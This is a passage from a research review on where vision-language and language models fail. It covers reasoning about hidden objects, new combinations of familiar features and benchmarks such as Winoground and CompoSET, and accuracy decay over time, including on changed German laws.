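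That model was still the best of the eight tested. Its balanced accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 99.4% for people. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on boxes that hid a target and accuracy on boxes that hid only background. The model missed 0.8% of the hidden targets but reported one behind 10.7% of the boxes that had none. Over the 1,672 photographs, this comes to about 4 misses and 125 false reports. Across the eight models, the average miss rate was 5.9% and the average false-report rate was 39.3%.

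Most of the false reports don't seem to come from the wording of the question. When Lin and colleagues showed three of the models a black box on a blank background, two never reported a hidden object. The third, Qwen3-VL, reported one 11% of the time, compared with 41% for the photographs. The models seem to assume that a visible group of objects continues behind the box, even when the layout of the objects suggests otherwise.

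Liu and colleagues found the opposite bias, with models too often failing to identify objects as partly hidden. VLMs therefore don't consistently overestimate or underestimate occlusion, and correcting the bias on one task could worsen it on the other.

Sometimes the right response is to decline to answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, placed furniture in front of objects in computer-generated rooms. When less than 5% of an object remained visible, the correct answer to a question about its position or size was "cannot determine". These are the results for four of the eight models:

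| Model | Correct when the view was sufficient | Correctly answered "cannot determine" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% |
| Guessing | 32.3% | 23.3% |

GPT-5.4 answered more of the answerable questions correctly than the older GPT-4o, but was far less likely to decline to answer when it should have. Models did well when asked directly whether the object was visible, so they often had the information they needed to decline. Instructing GPT-5-mini to check visibility first raised its correct refusals from 8.4% to 30.4%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2% to 54.7%. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on similar scenes improved both its refusals and its accuracy.

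### Pedestrians behind vehicles

None of these studies measured how often a driving system detects a pedestrian behind a vehicle. The closest evidence comes from counting objects in street scenes. *Beyond Visible Evidence* (Arib, Akter and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph with two people, one hidden, in which CountGD counts only the visible one. The paper's own system, CountOCC, estimates the features the network would have produced if nothing had been in the way, and counts both.

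On KINS, a dataset of street scenes with natural occlusion, CountGD's count was wrong by an average of 31.8 objects. Training it on images with artificial masks cut this to 14.3, and CountOCC's average error was 10.7. CountGD was probably counting many things that weren't there, because a count can be too low by 32 only if at least 32 objects of that type are present, which must be rare for people in a street scene. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from fewer false counts rather than fewer missed pedestrians.

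Tests on single images also leave out information that a car would have. Its cameras may have recorded a pedestrian before a van blocked the view, and a system that tracks people over time could use those earlier frames. If the pedestrian was never visible, better recognition wouldn't help, and the car would have to slow down because someone might be there.

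## Can models handle familiar things in new combinations?

In controlled experiments, accuracy often drops sharply when models are tested on new combinations of familiar features (compositional novelty), such as a blue cube after training on only red cubes and blue spheres. Large models trained on web data do better, but it is hard to tell whether they are recombining what they learned or were trained on more of the combinations.

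### New combinations and mixed-up properties

A model can also go wrong with combinations it knows well. Given a picture of a red cube next to a blue cylinder, it might report a blue cube because it has detected both colours and both shapes but not which colour belongs to which shape. This is a failure of attribute binding. Compositional novelty, by contrast, can cause errors even when the picture contains only one object and there is nothing to mix up.

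Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025) showed both problems in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*. They fine-tuned three models on computer-generated images of coloured shapes, then tested them on the colour and shape pairs from training and on new pairs. Each image contained two objects, and the model had to choose the correct label from five. Two of the wrong labels mixed up the colours and shapes in the image, so detecting the colours and shapes separately was not enough. In a second test, the models had to identify which shape was to the left or right of the other.

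| Model | Colours, trained pairs | Colours, new pairs | Left/right, trained | Left/right, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 21.6% | 34.3% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| CLIP | 75.4% | 23.4% | 72.2% | 34.8% |
| Diffusion Classifier | 51.9% | 73.0% | 34.7% | 38.3% |
| ViLT | 99.9% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 25.5% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Before fine-tuning, CLIP named about 81% of single objects correctly but performed close to chance on images with two, which is a binding failure. Fine-tuning largely fixed this for the trained pairs but not at all for new ones. ViLT, which processes the image and the text in one network, kept most of its accuracy on new pairs. Diffusion Classifier, which is built from an image generator, did better on the new pairs than on the trained ones. The new pairs may have been easier, since CLIP also did better on them before fine-tuning.

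None of the models could reliably tell left from right in new arrangements. CLIP failed partly because its text network gave "cube left sphere" and "cube right sphere" nearly the same vector. ViLT's left/right figures may contain a copying error, since three of its four published results repeat those from before fine-tuning, shifted by one column.

### Why no dataset covers every combination

The number of combinations grows by multiplication. A vocabulary of 1,000 adjectives and 10,000 nouns allows 10 million adjective-noun pairs. If each pair describes an object, there are about 50 trillion ways to put two of these objects in one picture. By comparison, LAION-400M, a widely used collection of captioned web images, has about 400 million examples.

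*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) tabulates which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, and most of the table is empty. Plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" appear rarely or never. The problem is somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because some empty cells describe things that hardly exist, such as electric cheese, and the caption of a photograph of a tiny seat may just say "chair". But collecting more images would still leave many gaps.

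*Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) proves that data about some arrangements of objects can't determine what happens in other arrangements without further assumptions. In the paper's traffic example, no car in the training scenes is controlled by more than one signal. A car might brake if any of its signals shows "walk" to pedestrians, or only if an odd number of them do. These two rules agree in every training scene, so no amount of such data could distinguish them. At a junction where two signals both show "walk" and nobody is crossing, the car brakes 80% of the time under the first rule and 20% under the second, because the example includes some random driver behaviour. A model can only get the new junction right if it has a suitable assumption about how the effects of several signals combine.

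### Diversity and quantity

Uselis and colleagues measured how many combinations an image classifier needs to see in training. They took two concepts, such as colour and shape, with n possible values each, giving n² combinations. Each value appeared in k combinations during training, so the network learned from n × k combinations and was tested on the remaining n × (n − k). With n = 4 and k = 2, for example, it trained on eight combinations and was tested on the other eight. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on several datasets of digits, simple shapes and rendered animals, and varied other properties such as position.

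With n = 3 and k = 2, accuracy was near 100% on the trained combinations. On unseen combinations, accuracy at naming coloured digits fell by about 78 points. But in every dataset, accuracy on at least one concept fell much less, by between 3 points (orientation) and 17 points (object colour).

Uselis and colleagues then increased the number of training images at least fourfold without adding combinations, and accuracy on unseen combinations still fell by 60 to 80 points. But this experiment used k = 1, which makes the task nearly impossible. If every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, a network can classify every training image correctly by colour alone, however many there are. The result shows that more images can't replace missing combinations, but it is weaker evidence about whether they help once each digit has appeared in several colours.

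Adding values or combinations did improve accuracy. The researchers describe three stages, which they distinguish partly with a probe trained on all the combinations:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | About chance |
| 25–75% | About 100% | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | About 100% | Over 90% on most datasets |

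In the middle stage, the network contains the information, but a classifier fitted to the training combinations decodes it incorrectly for new ones. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the best version of each network by its results on the test combinations. Web data can't come close to covering 75% of all combinations, so the last row would be discouraging if large models needed the same coverage.

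### Adding and subtracting concepts

In the third stage the network's representations become roughly additive. The vector for a coloured shape is then the sum of one vector for the colour and another for the shape:

f(colour, shape) = u(colour) + v(shape)

Suppose that a network represents images with just two numbers:

red square = (3, 1), blue square = (1, 1), blue circle = (1, 4)

It has never met a red circle, but the other three vectors determine where one must go:

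red square + blue circle − blue square = (3 + 1 − 1, 1 + 4 − 1) = (3, 4)

The vectors for "blue" and "square" cancel, leaving "red" plus "circle". A classifier that reads the colour from the first number and the shape from the second will classify the red circle correctly without a training example of one.

Uselis and colleagues prove that with additive representations, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others perfectly. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 combinations would do. The theorem has several conditions:

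- The representations are exactly additive.
- The 2n concept vectors are almost fully independent of one another, spanning 2n − 1 dimensions.
- Each trained combination has the same number of images, and other properties vary evenly.
- The trained combinations form a ring, such as red with squares and circles, green with circles and triangles, and blue with triangles and squares.

Averaging the images of each trained combination gives 2n equations, each with a sum of two unknown vectors, one for the colour and one for the shape. The proof solves these equations for the separate vectors, then builds a classifier for each concept that ignores the other. The ring matters because it links all the equations. If red and blue came only with squares and circles, and green and yellow only with triangles and stars, each colour and shape would still appear in two combinations, but the equations would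 not determine the vector for a red triangle.

Real models fall short of the first condition. Uselis and colleagues estimated the concept vectors of pretrained networks from two combinations per value, then used those vectors to classify the remaining combinations. On each dataset, the best network exceeded 90% accuracy for at least one concept. CLIP was best with colour, and DINOv2, a vision network trained without captions, was best with properties such as shape and size. No network was close to perfect on every concept. When the researchers trained more flexible classifiers on top of the networks, the pretrained ones clearly outperformed those trained from scratch, but every network still improved as the number of combinations grew.

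A follow-up, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), measured how additive such networks are. Sums of concept vectors explained 40–60% of the variation in the representations of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. The independence condition is also doubtful, because concepts such as size and position took up at most four dimensions, so the vectors for a dozen sizes could not all be independent.

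Networks with more additive representations were also more accurate on unseen combinations. This doesn't show that additivity caused the accuracy, because a better network could have both. The follow-up therefore proves that additivity is necessary, and that the vectors for different concepts must vary at right angles to one another. But the proof assumes a simple classifier that is right about every combination and assigns the same probabilities whichever permitted set of examples it learned from. A network that only has to be right most of the time could do without exact additivity.

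### How new is the combination?

Some new combinations resemble the training data more closely than others. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, a 2025 study by IBM and ETH Zurich, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models and varied a similarity index, c. This index is the smallest number of relevant properties that a test image may share with its closest training example.

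Suppose a model has to name an object's size, shape and colour. At c = 2, the training data may contain no small blue cubes, but it does contain small cubes, blue cubes and small blue objects. At c = 1, some of those pairs are missing too. At c = 0, an individual property, such as a colour, can also be missing.

No model could handle c = 0 on any dataset. On two of the simpler datasets, most models scored about 100% at c = 2 or above but struggled at c = 1. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether networks recombine concepts just because they used different values of c.

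In the IBM study, pretrained models generally did worse than models trained from scratch, the reverse of what Uselis and colleagues found. The IBM study fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, whereas Uselis and colleagues left theirs unchanged and trained only a classifier on top. Fine-tuning on a limited set of combinations may have damaged representations that were useful for combinations not in the training data.

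Camposampiero and colleagues gave each property its own network, which beat the best ordinary design by 21 points on average but made the model four to seven times as large. Their smaller alternative, the Attribute Invariant Network, gives each property its own first layer and shares the rest. It improved a small ResNet's average accuracy by 23 points while adding 6–16% to its size. The gains ranged from 10 points on images of cars (34% to 44%) to 55 points on images from abstract reasoning puzzles (11% to 66%). During training, errors about colour can't alter the layer reserved for shape, which discourages the network from using one as a clue to the other. The method needs a fixed list of properties and a label for each, so it would be hard to apply to ordinary web photographs.

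Another idea is to separate objects instead of properties. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, compared DINOv2, which represents an image as 256 vectors for small patches, with a version that compresses these into seven "slots", ideally one per object. They trained a second network to answer questions about rendered scenes, using 80%, 40% or 20% of the possible objects, and tested it on objects it had never met. On CLEVRTex, one of their three datasets, the results were:

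| Objects in training | Small answering network: patches → slots | Large answering network: patches → slots |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5% → 76.5% | 85.4% → 82.5% |
| 40% | 58.8% → 71.1% | 70.3% → 73.3% |
| 20% | 50.0% → 55.6% | 55.4% → 55.5% |

Slots helped most when the answering network was small. On the other two datasets, they changed accuracy by between −3.5 and +1.6 points. The variety of training objects mattered far more. With nearly every model, about 16,000 images from the most varied training set gave results at least as good as 40,000 from the next most varied. This is better evidence that variety matters more than quantity than the k = 1 experiment, because here the objects' properties did not coincide perfectly.

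Kapl and colleagues also gave the answering network a list of each object's true properties in place of an image. Its accuracy on new CLEVRTex objects was almost 100% after training on 80% of the objects, but at best about 80% after training on 20%. The part of the system that reasons about the objects also has to handle new combinations, so perfect vision alone would not have solved the problem.

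### SCAN and COGS

Researchers had met the same difficulty in text. The SCAN benchmark, which Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018, requires a model to translate commands into actions. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) gives the example of "jump twice and walk right", which becomes "JUMP JUMP RTURN WALK". In one version, the model learns "jump" only on its own but learns other verbs in longer commands such as "walk twice", and must then translate "jump twice". According to *CompoST* (2025), the recurrent networks of the time succeeded only when test commands closely resembled the training commands.

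COGS, from 2020, uses sentences that are closer to ordinary English. The model has to convert "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical formula stating that there was an act of eating, that a hedgehog did it and that the cake was eaten. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives the full formula. A test sentence might then use "hedgehog" as the object of a verb when the training sentences had used it only as the subject. Transformers scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16–35% on new ones, according to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026).

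Specialised methods later reached near-perfect scores on both benchmarks. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) points out that these methods needed either extra training data or major changes to the network that nobody had shown to work more widely.

Researchers still use SCAN and COGS to compare training methods, but they learn little from these tests about current chat models. The tests' difficulty depends on controlling what the model has learned. Web text contains "jump twice" and many sentences about hedgehogs, so the combinations are not new to a model trained on it. A comparable test for a chat model would need invented words or rules.

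### Winoground, ARO and SugarCrepe

The best-known tests for image-text models mainly measure binding, because their makers could not control which combinations the models had met in training. Winoground (2022) has 400 items, each with two images and two captions made of the same words, like "the dog chasing the cat" and "the cat chasing the dog". A model rates how well each caption fits each image, and gets the item right only if both correct pairings score higher than both wrong ones. A model that scored at random would get one item in six right, since 4 of the 24 possible rankings put the two correct pairings on top. People score about 85.5%.

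ARO, also from 2022, pairs an image with a correct caption and a rearranged one. An item might contrast "a man riding a horse" with "a horse riding a man". A model can reject the second caption without using the picture, because horses don't ride men. Researchers found that models could solve some items in tests of this kind by comparing the captions alone, so a high score was weak evidence of understanding the image.

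SugarCrepe (2023) aims to fix this by using more natural wrong captions and filtering to remove giveaways. Pearson and colleagues note that the correct caption is still more likely to resemble the training text, which leaves one clue. Scoring a language model that receives only the captions is a useful check on any such benchmark.

Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, tested 22 models of the CLIP type on several benchmarks, including a new one of their own. These are the scores for three of them:

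| Model | Winoground | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ | CompoSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | 7.5% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 4.4% |
| CLoVe | 4.8% | 84.9% | 56.1% | 5.5% |
| SigLIP-2 SO400M | 15.2% | 84.3% | 75.8% | 13.9% |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 50% | 50% | 16.7% |

CLoVe's developers trained it on deliberately wrong captions. Of the 14 models with detailed results, it had the highest score on SugarCrepe and the lowest on SugarCrepe++, a successor that also tests whether models can handle rewording. CLoVe may have learned to spot the type of wrong caption in SugarCrepe rather than to bind words to objects.

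CompoSET pairs each computer-generated scene with a copy that has one edit, so only 8% of the pixels differ on average. In Winoground and similar tests, about 97% differ, and a model may be able to match captions to images using unrelated differences. When the edit changed the colour of one object, the 22 models got 17–52% of items right. When it swapped the colours of two objects, 21 of the 22 got less than 6% right. These models can often detect that a colour is present without representing which object has it.

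Delisle and Perona interpret scores below chance as a systematic preference for the wrong pairing, but a simpler bias could also produce them. If a model gives one caption a slightly higher score for both images, it fails the item every time. On another benchmark, CLIP chose correctly for 92% of images when the right word was "on" and for 22% when it was "under".

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, propose a score that removes much of this bias. It counts an item as right if the two correct pairings have a higher total score than the two wrong ones. On Winoground this raises a SigLIP model from 10% to 67%, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, from 69.8% to 91.4%. They describe the second result as the first to surpass people. But guessing scores 50% on the new measure, and the human figure of 85.5% comes from the older, stricter measure, so GPT-4.1's 69.8% is the fairer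 comparison. The new score also uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one image, which would not help someone checking whether a description fits a single photograph.

Chat models do better than CLIP-type models on these tests, though not uniformly. On 200 CompoSET items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 42.5%, with a margin of error of about 7 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 12% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13%. The format was part of the problem, since Gemini chose the right image 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30% when it came second. SugarCrepe is now too easy to distinguish the better models from one another, and *COCO-Tree* (2025) describes the scores of even open VLMs as already extremely high. Stronger models than these were available by December 2026, so the best systems can probably score higher.

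### Whether scale solves the problem

The optimistic view is that larger models and datasets will make these failures disappear. Scores have risen with scale. On Winoground, GPT-4.1 scored about 11 points above the previous best result, which was 58.8% from GPT-4V with special prompting. More data also leaves fewer combinations that are new to the model, and users may not care whether a correct answer came from recombining concepts or from similar training examples.

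Sceptics argue that training on more data hides the weakness. A larger web dataset contains more of the common combinations, which are also the most likely to appear in tests, so scores can rise while performance on rare combinations stays poor. A self-driving car might handle all the usual vehicles in the usual places but still fail when a boat is lying across a motorway.

The controlled experiments support part of each view. More images of the same combinations help little, but enough variety can produce additive representations, which work for combinations absent from the training data. A model could therefore learn to recombine concepts through scale if the extra data is varied enough. The pretrained vision networks had learned representations that were only partly additive. However, the experiments used small networks and mostly artificial images, so they can't show how well the largest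 chat models recombine concepts.

CLIP-type models may fail at binding for a different reason. They compress a whole scene into one vector before comparing it with a caption, and the larger ones still scored below chance on CompoSET. ViLT succeeded on new colour pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on CompoSET, which suggests that processing the image and text together helps in a way that more data alone may not.

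Testing whether a model can recombine concepts requires combinations that are absent from its training data but whose parts are common there. A developer can withhold some combinations from training, as Uselis and colleagues did. Outsiders can't do this for a chat model whose training data is secret, and even a very strange picture might resemble something in that data.

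## How does performance change as the world and its language change over time?

Models usually do worse on text and images produced after their training data, and the drop in performance tends to grow with time. But on some tasks performance barely changes over many years, and on others models do better on newer material than on older.

Three kinds of change can contribute:

- People use new words and discuss new topics. Text from before late 2019 doesn't contain "COVID-19", so a language model trained on it has no reason to expect the word.
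- Facts and rules change, and the right answers change with them (concept shift).
- People photograph different things, or photograph the same things differently. Before 2020, a web picture labelled "mask" was more likely to show a masquerade than a surgical mask.

A model can be out of date in one of these ways but not the others. For example, it might process 2025 English well but still give 2023 tax rates.

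### Testing language models on later text

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) began time-ordered testing of modern language models in *Mind the Gap*. They trained two models of the same design on the same amount of text and tested both on the same articles from 2018 and 2019. One model's training text stopped in September 2017, while the other's included articles from the test years. Any difference in performance therefore came from the dates of the training text.

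They measured perplexity, which comes from the probability P that the model gave to each word that actually appeared:

Perplexity = exp(average of −ln P)

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely words.

| Test text | Training includes the test years | Training stops in 2017 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
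| News | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| News, larger collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The gap widened as the test articles got further from 2017. In the larger news collection, about 35% of the up-to-date model's training text came from the test years, compared with 6% in the smaller one. This gave the up-to-date model a bigger advantage in the larger collection, so the 16% figure doesn't show that the larger collection changed faster than the smaller one.

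Losses on particular words were much larger than the averages. Predictions worsened most for names and numbers, and they worsened faster for articles on politics and sport than for articles on lifestyle. For 287 words that were new or had become much more common, such as "Novichok", the outdated model's perplexity was 110, compared with 22 for all words. Perplexity was about 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article, but 76 the second time if the first was still within the text the model could use, because the model could then copy the word. Supplying a model with current documents works partly for the same reason.

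Making the model bigger did not solve the problem. A smaller model with recent training text could beat one 60% larger without it.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) was an early benchmark that extended time-ordered testing to images and hospital records. Its five datasets contain American yearbook portraits, satellite photographs, patient records, news headlines and the titles of scientific papers. Performance was 20% lower on average in later periods than in the training period, and none of 13 existing methods closed the gap. Because Yao and colleagues only accepted datasets in which performance dropped substantially over time, the benchmark shows that temporal drift can be severe but can't be used to estimate how often it is.

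### A separate model for each year of web text

In October 2026, Thomas and colleagues published a more systematic test. They took three large collections of web text, the longest covering 2013 to 2025, and trained a new language model on each year of each collection. Every model had 411 million parameters and trained on about 8.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then tested each model on text from the other years.

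Some years' text is harder to predict for any model. To allow for this, they calculated the excess loss:

ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

L(s,t) is the loss of a model trained on text from year s and tested on text from year t. The excess loss, L(s,t) − L(t,t), is how much higher that loss is than the loss of a model trained on text from year t. If a model trained on 2015 text has a loss of 3.10 on 2020 text, and a model trained on 2020 text has a loss of 3.00, the excess loss is 0.10. Testing both models on the same text controls for how hard that text is to predict.

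In all three collections, the excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly with distance in time. It was also greater when a model trained on an earlier year had to predict a later one than the other way round. One likely reason is that writers in 2020 still discussed the events of 2015, whereas nobody in 2015 could mention those of 2020. This asymmetry hurts users, because a deployed model always has to handle text written after its training data.

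Part of the change may come from how the text was collected. All three collections draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In 2017, the archive widened its coverage, and the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. The estimated share of AI-generated text also rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A model that processes web pages does face these shifts, but the questions people ask a chatbot may not have changed as much.

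The single-year models also exaggerate the problem compared with commercial ones, which learn from many years of text at once.

### Scores that rise with time

Performance can fall or rise as the test material gets newer. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, on two sets of dated questions. In one, the models identified which papers a scientific paragraph cited, and both models did worse on more recent papers. In the other, StreamingQA, they answered questions about news stories without access to documents, and both did better on more recent stories.

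The StreamingQA stories date from 2007 to 2020, and GPT-5.6 came out in 2026, so its rising scores don't show that it performs well on events after its training. It may have learned more about recent stories because the web contains more text about them.

The falling citation scores may also have another explanation. The options for each question were all the papers cited in the same article, so if newer articles cite more papers, their questions have more wrong options and are harder even for an up-to-date model. Excess loss avoids this problem by comparing each model with one trained on data from the test year, but that requires training a new model for every year of the benchmark, which nobody can do for a model like GPT-5.6.

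### Predicting next year's score

Most benchmarks combine questions from many years into one score. Suppose a model scores 70%, 68%, 66% and 64% on questions from four successive years, then 62% on questions from the fifth. The average of the first four scores, 67%, overestimates the fifth by 5 points, while the fourth score alone overestimates it by only 2.

Thomas and colleagues checked whether the latest score is generally the better guide. They used 12 datasets and 13 open models, six of which they also ran in a reasoning mode. They also tried methods that extrapolate from the whole series of past scores, including simple exponential smoothing, which gives recent scores more weight, and Chronos-2, an AI forecasting model. These were the average errors in predicting the next period's score:

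| Prediction | Yearly scores (points) | Monthly scores (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Predicting a model's score from its latest score instead of the average of its past scores cut the error by 35% for yearly scores and 20% for monthly ones. The yearly gain is only about one point, but that can decide which of two similar models looks better. On the task of sorting scientific papers by subject, Llama-3.1-70B ranked higher by average past score in all 11 predicted years, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B performed better in 10 of them.

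The latest monthly score predicted models' scores more accurately than the long-run average did, but it was a worse guide for choosing between models. Most of its extra accuracy came from changes that affected every model alike, such as an unusually hard month, and these don't alter the ranking. A developer with monthly results would do better with a forecasting method such as Chronos-2, which improved both the predictions and the choices.

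Many of the questions were older than the models, so these results partly reflect changes in the questions rather than the aging of the models. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems published between May 2023 and April 2025, allows a stricter check. On this benchmark, predicting from the latest score cut the error by 45%, from 15.5 points to 8.5. When Thomas and colleagues used only problems published after each model's training cutoff, for both the past scores and the predictions, the reduction was 39%.

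### Do more accurate models decay faster?

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) compared how quickly different types of model lose accuracy. One task was to tell male from female students in yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. They trained each model on all the portraits up to a given year, tested it on later ones, and repeated this for many cutoff years.

Convolutional networks, which detect local patterns such as the shape of an eye or a hairline, were the most accurate at first. The largest dropped 13.7 points, from about 93% on the period its training data covered to 79% on later years. The smallest multilayer perceptron, a simpler network whose design doesn't account for how an image is arranged, dropped 7.1 points, from 69% to 62%.

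Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a model accurate in one period are often the first to stop being informative. Their maps of which pixels influenced each model's predictions support this. The convolutional network relied on small areas around the eyes, while the perceptron used the whole frame, including the background.

But the perceptron had less accuracy to lose. Guessing scores about 50% on this task, so the convolutional network's lead over guessing fell from 43 points to 29, a 32% drop, while the perceptron's fell from 19 points to 12, a 36% drop. By this measure the perceptron was no more robust, and it was 17 points less accurate on later years. The convolutional network is the better choice unless it will go without an update for a very long time, because all the models approached chance over the longest gaps. Size may also matter, since the smallest versions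 of several designs lost less accuracy than the larger ones.

Networks pretrained on other images, with only a final classifier trained on the portraits, lost 7.9 to 10.4 points. These losses may understate the effect of time, because a classifier trained on portraits up to 1950 still uses features learned from later images if the underlying network was trained on modern web photographs.

The same issue affects their test on scientific papers, where most models lost only about 3 points when sorting papers from later years into seven subjects. All of them used language networks pretrained on a large body of text, and Holzinger and Colletti suggest that these networks had already learned the later vocabulary. The task was also easier than the one in Wild-Time, which uses papers from the same archive. Yao and colleagues had their models choose among 172 categories from the title alone, while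 Holzinger and Colletti also supplied the abstract. How stable a subject looks can therefore depend on how fine a distinction the model has to make.

### Outdated laws

The correct answer to a legal question can change when the law does. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) give the example of a German tenant who receives a notice of termination in February 2025 and objects by email. The law required a signed letter until 1 January 2025, when an email became enough. A model that applies the old rule would wrongly tell the tenant that the objection is invalid.

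They wrote 115 questions of this kind with the help of an AI model, and legal experts checked them. Each question depends on a change in German law after 1 November 2024, a date later than the training data of the two models they tested. The models answered from memory, with ordinary web search, or with the text of statutes from a database that returned only the versions in force on the date of the case. These are the shares of answers that reached the right outcome:

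| Model | Memory only | Web search | Statutes filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |

Prior and colleagues point out that many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The models did worse because the old law gives the wrong answer to these questions, and knowing the old law better would lower the score further. When answering from memory, neither model gave an answer with fully correct legal reasoning. When the models were given the right statutes, the reasoning was fully correct in about half of their answers. Claude declined to answer 22 of the questions from memory, and ChatGPT declined none.

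These percentages apply to laws that have just changed. Most provisions stay the same from one year to the next, so the error rate on ordinary legal questions should be lower.

Medical images can have the same problem. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) notes that the definitions pathologists use to grade and stage tumours keep changing.

### Sliding from the past to the present

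A model can also make the opposite mistake and apply current rules to an old case. In another of the German questions, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge. The order was unlawful then but would have been lawful after the law changed in August 2017.

On 113 questions of this type, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 35% of the time from memory, 64% with web search and about 80% with statutes filtered by date. ChatGPT-5.2 scored 50%, 47% and 73%, so web search did not help it. With web search, the models scored 20 to 24 points higher on cases from after October 2014 than on earlier ones. There was no clear difference in the other conditions, which suggests that the search results were skewed towards newer versions of the law. The evidence that the models themselves are biased towards recent rules is weaker.

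Conversations create a similar risk because people rarely repeat the date. After asking who was the UK's prime minister in 2012, someone might ask who the deputy was and expect an answer for 2012. Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models*, generated over a million such conversations from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For questions whose answer has changed since the date under discussion, they counted how often a model gave the present-day answer:

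| Model | With correct earlier answers supplied | With the model's own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 16% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 25% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 23% | 28% |
| Six open models | 2–8% | About 1% or less |

Atri and colleagues suggest that strong knowledge of the present makes it harder for a model to keep answering as of an earlier date. But the open models may have given fewer present-day answers because they didn't know them. Even with correct earlier answers supplied, the open models got only 23% to 31% of all questions right, compared with 44% for ChatGPT-4. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, so newer ones may give present-day answers less often. A user can reduce the risk by repeating the date in each question, since the models did better with an explicit date.

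### Changes in photographs

The most direct test for images, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023). The paper added dates to 12.7 billion images and captions that appeared on the web between 2014 and 2022, then tested how well models matched images with their captions. It compared OpenAI's original CLIP models, whose training data ended in 2020, with similar open models whose data ran until 2022.

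On pairs from 2021 and 2022, OpenAI's models were about 8% less accurate than the newer models. They also did much worse on these pairs than on pairs from 2014 to 2016, while the newer models did about equally well on both. OpenAI's models are therefore unlikely to have just been weaker overall.

Much of the loss may have come from new topics rather than new kinds of picture, because the gap was especially wide for captions that mentioned COVID-19. OpenAI's models were only about 1% behind at recognising the everyday objects in ImageNet's classes, but about 4% behind on motor vehicles, whose designs change faster. On photographs from Flickr, the two groups of models held up equally well.

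Garg and colleagues also noticed changes in how people took pictures. Later images were of higher quality, and more of them showed objects in natural settings instead of against a plain white background. A model trained on older product photographs could perform poorly on such images even if the objects had not changed.

More recent results are mixed. Thomas and colleagues asked two of Google's Gemma 3 models whether Reddit posts, each with an image and a title, were true or fake. Both models did better on later posts, though all the posts were from 2012 to 2019, well before the models' training cutoff.

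Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, tested 37 models that match images with text, using 560 concepts in seven categories, one of which covers things that change over time. They counted a concept as recognised if the model's match between image and text was stronger than a threshold set for that model. Average recognition for all the categories together was:

| Release year of the models | Full set of images | Harder subset |
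|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| 2022 | 73.6% | 48.4% |
| 2023 | 62.9% | 41.1% |
| 2024 | 74.6% | 51.4% |
| 2025 | 72.5% | 52.4% |

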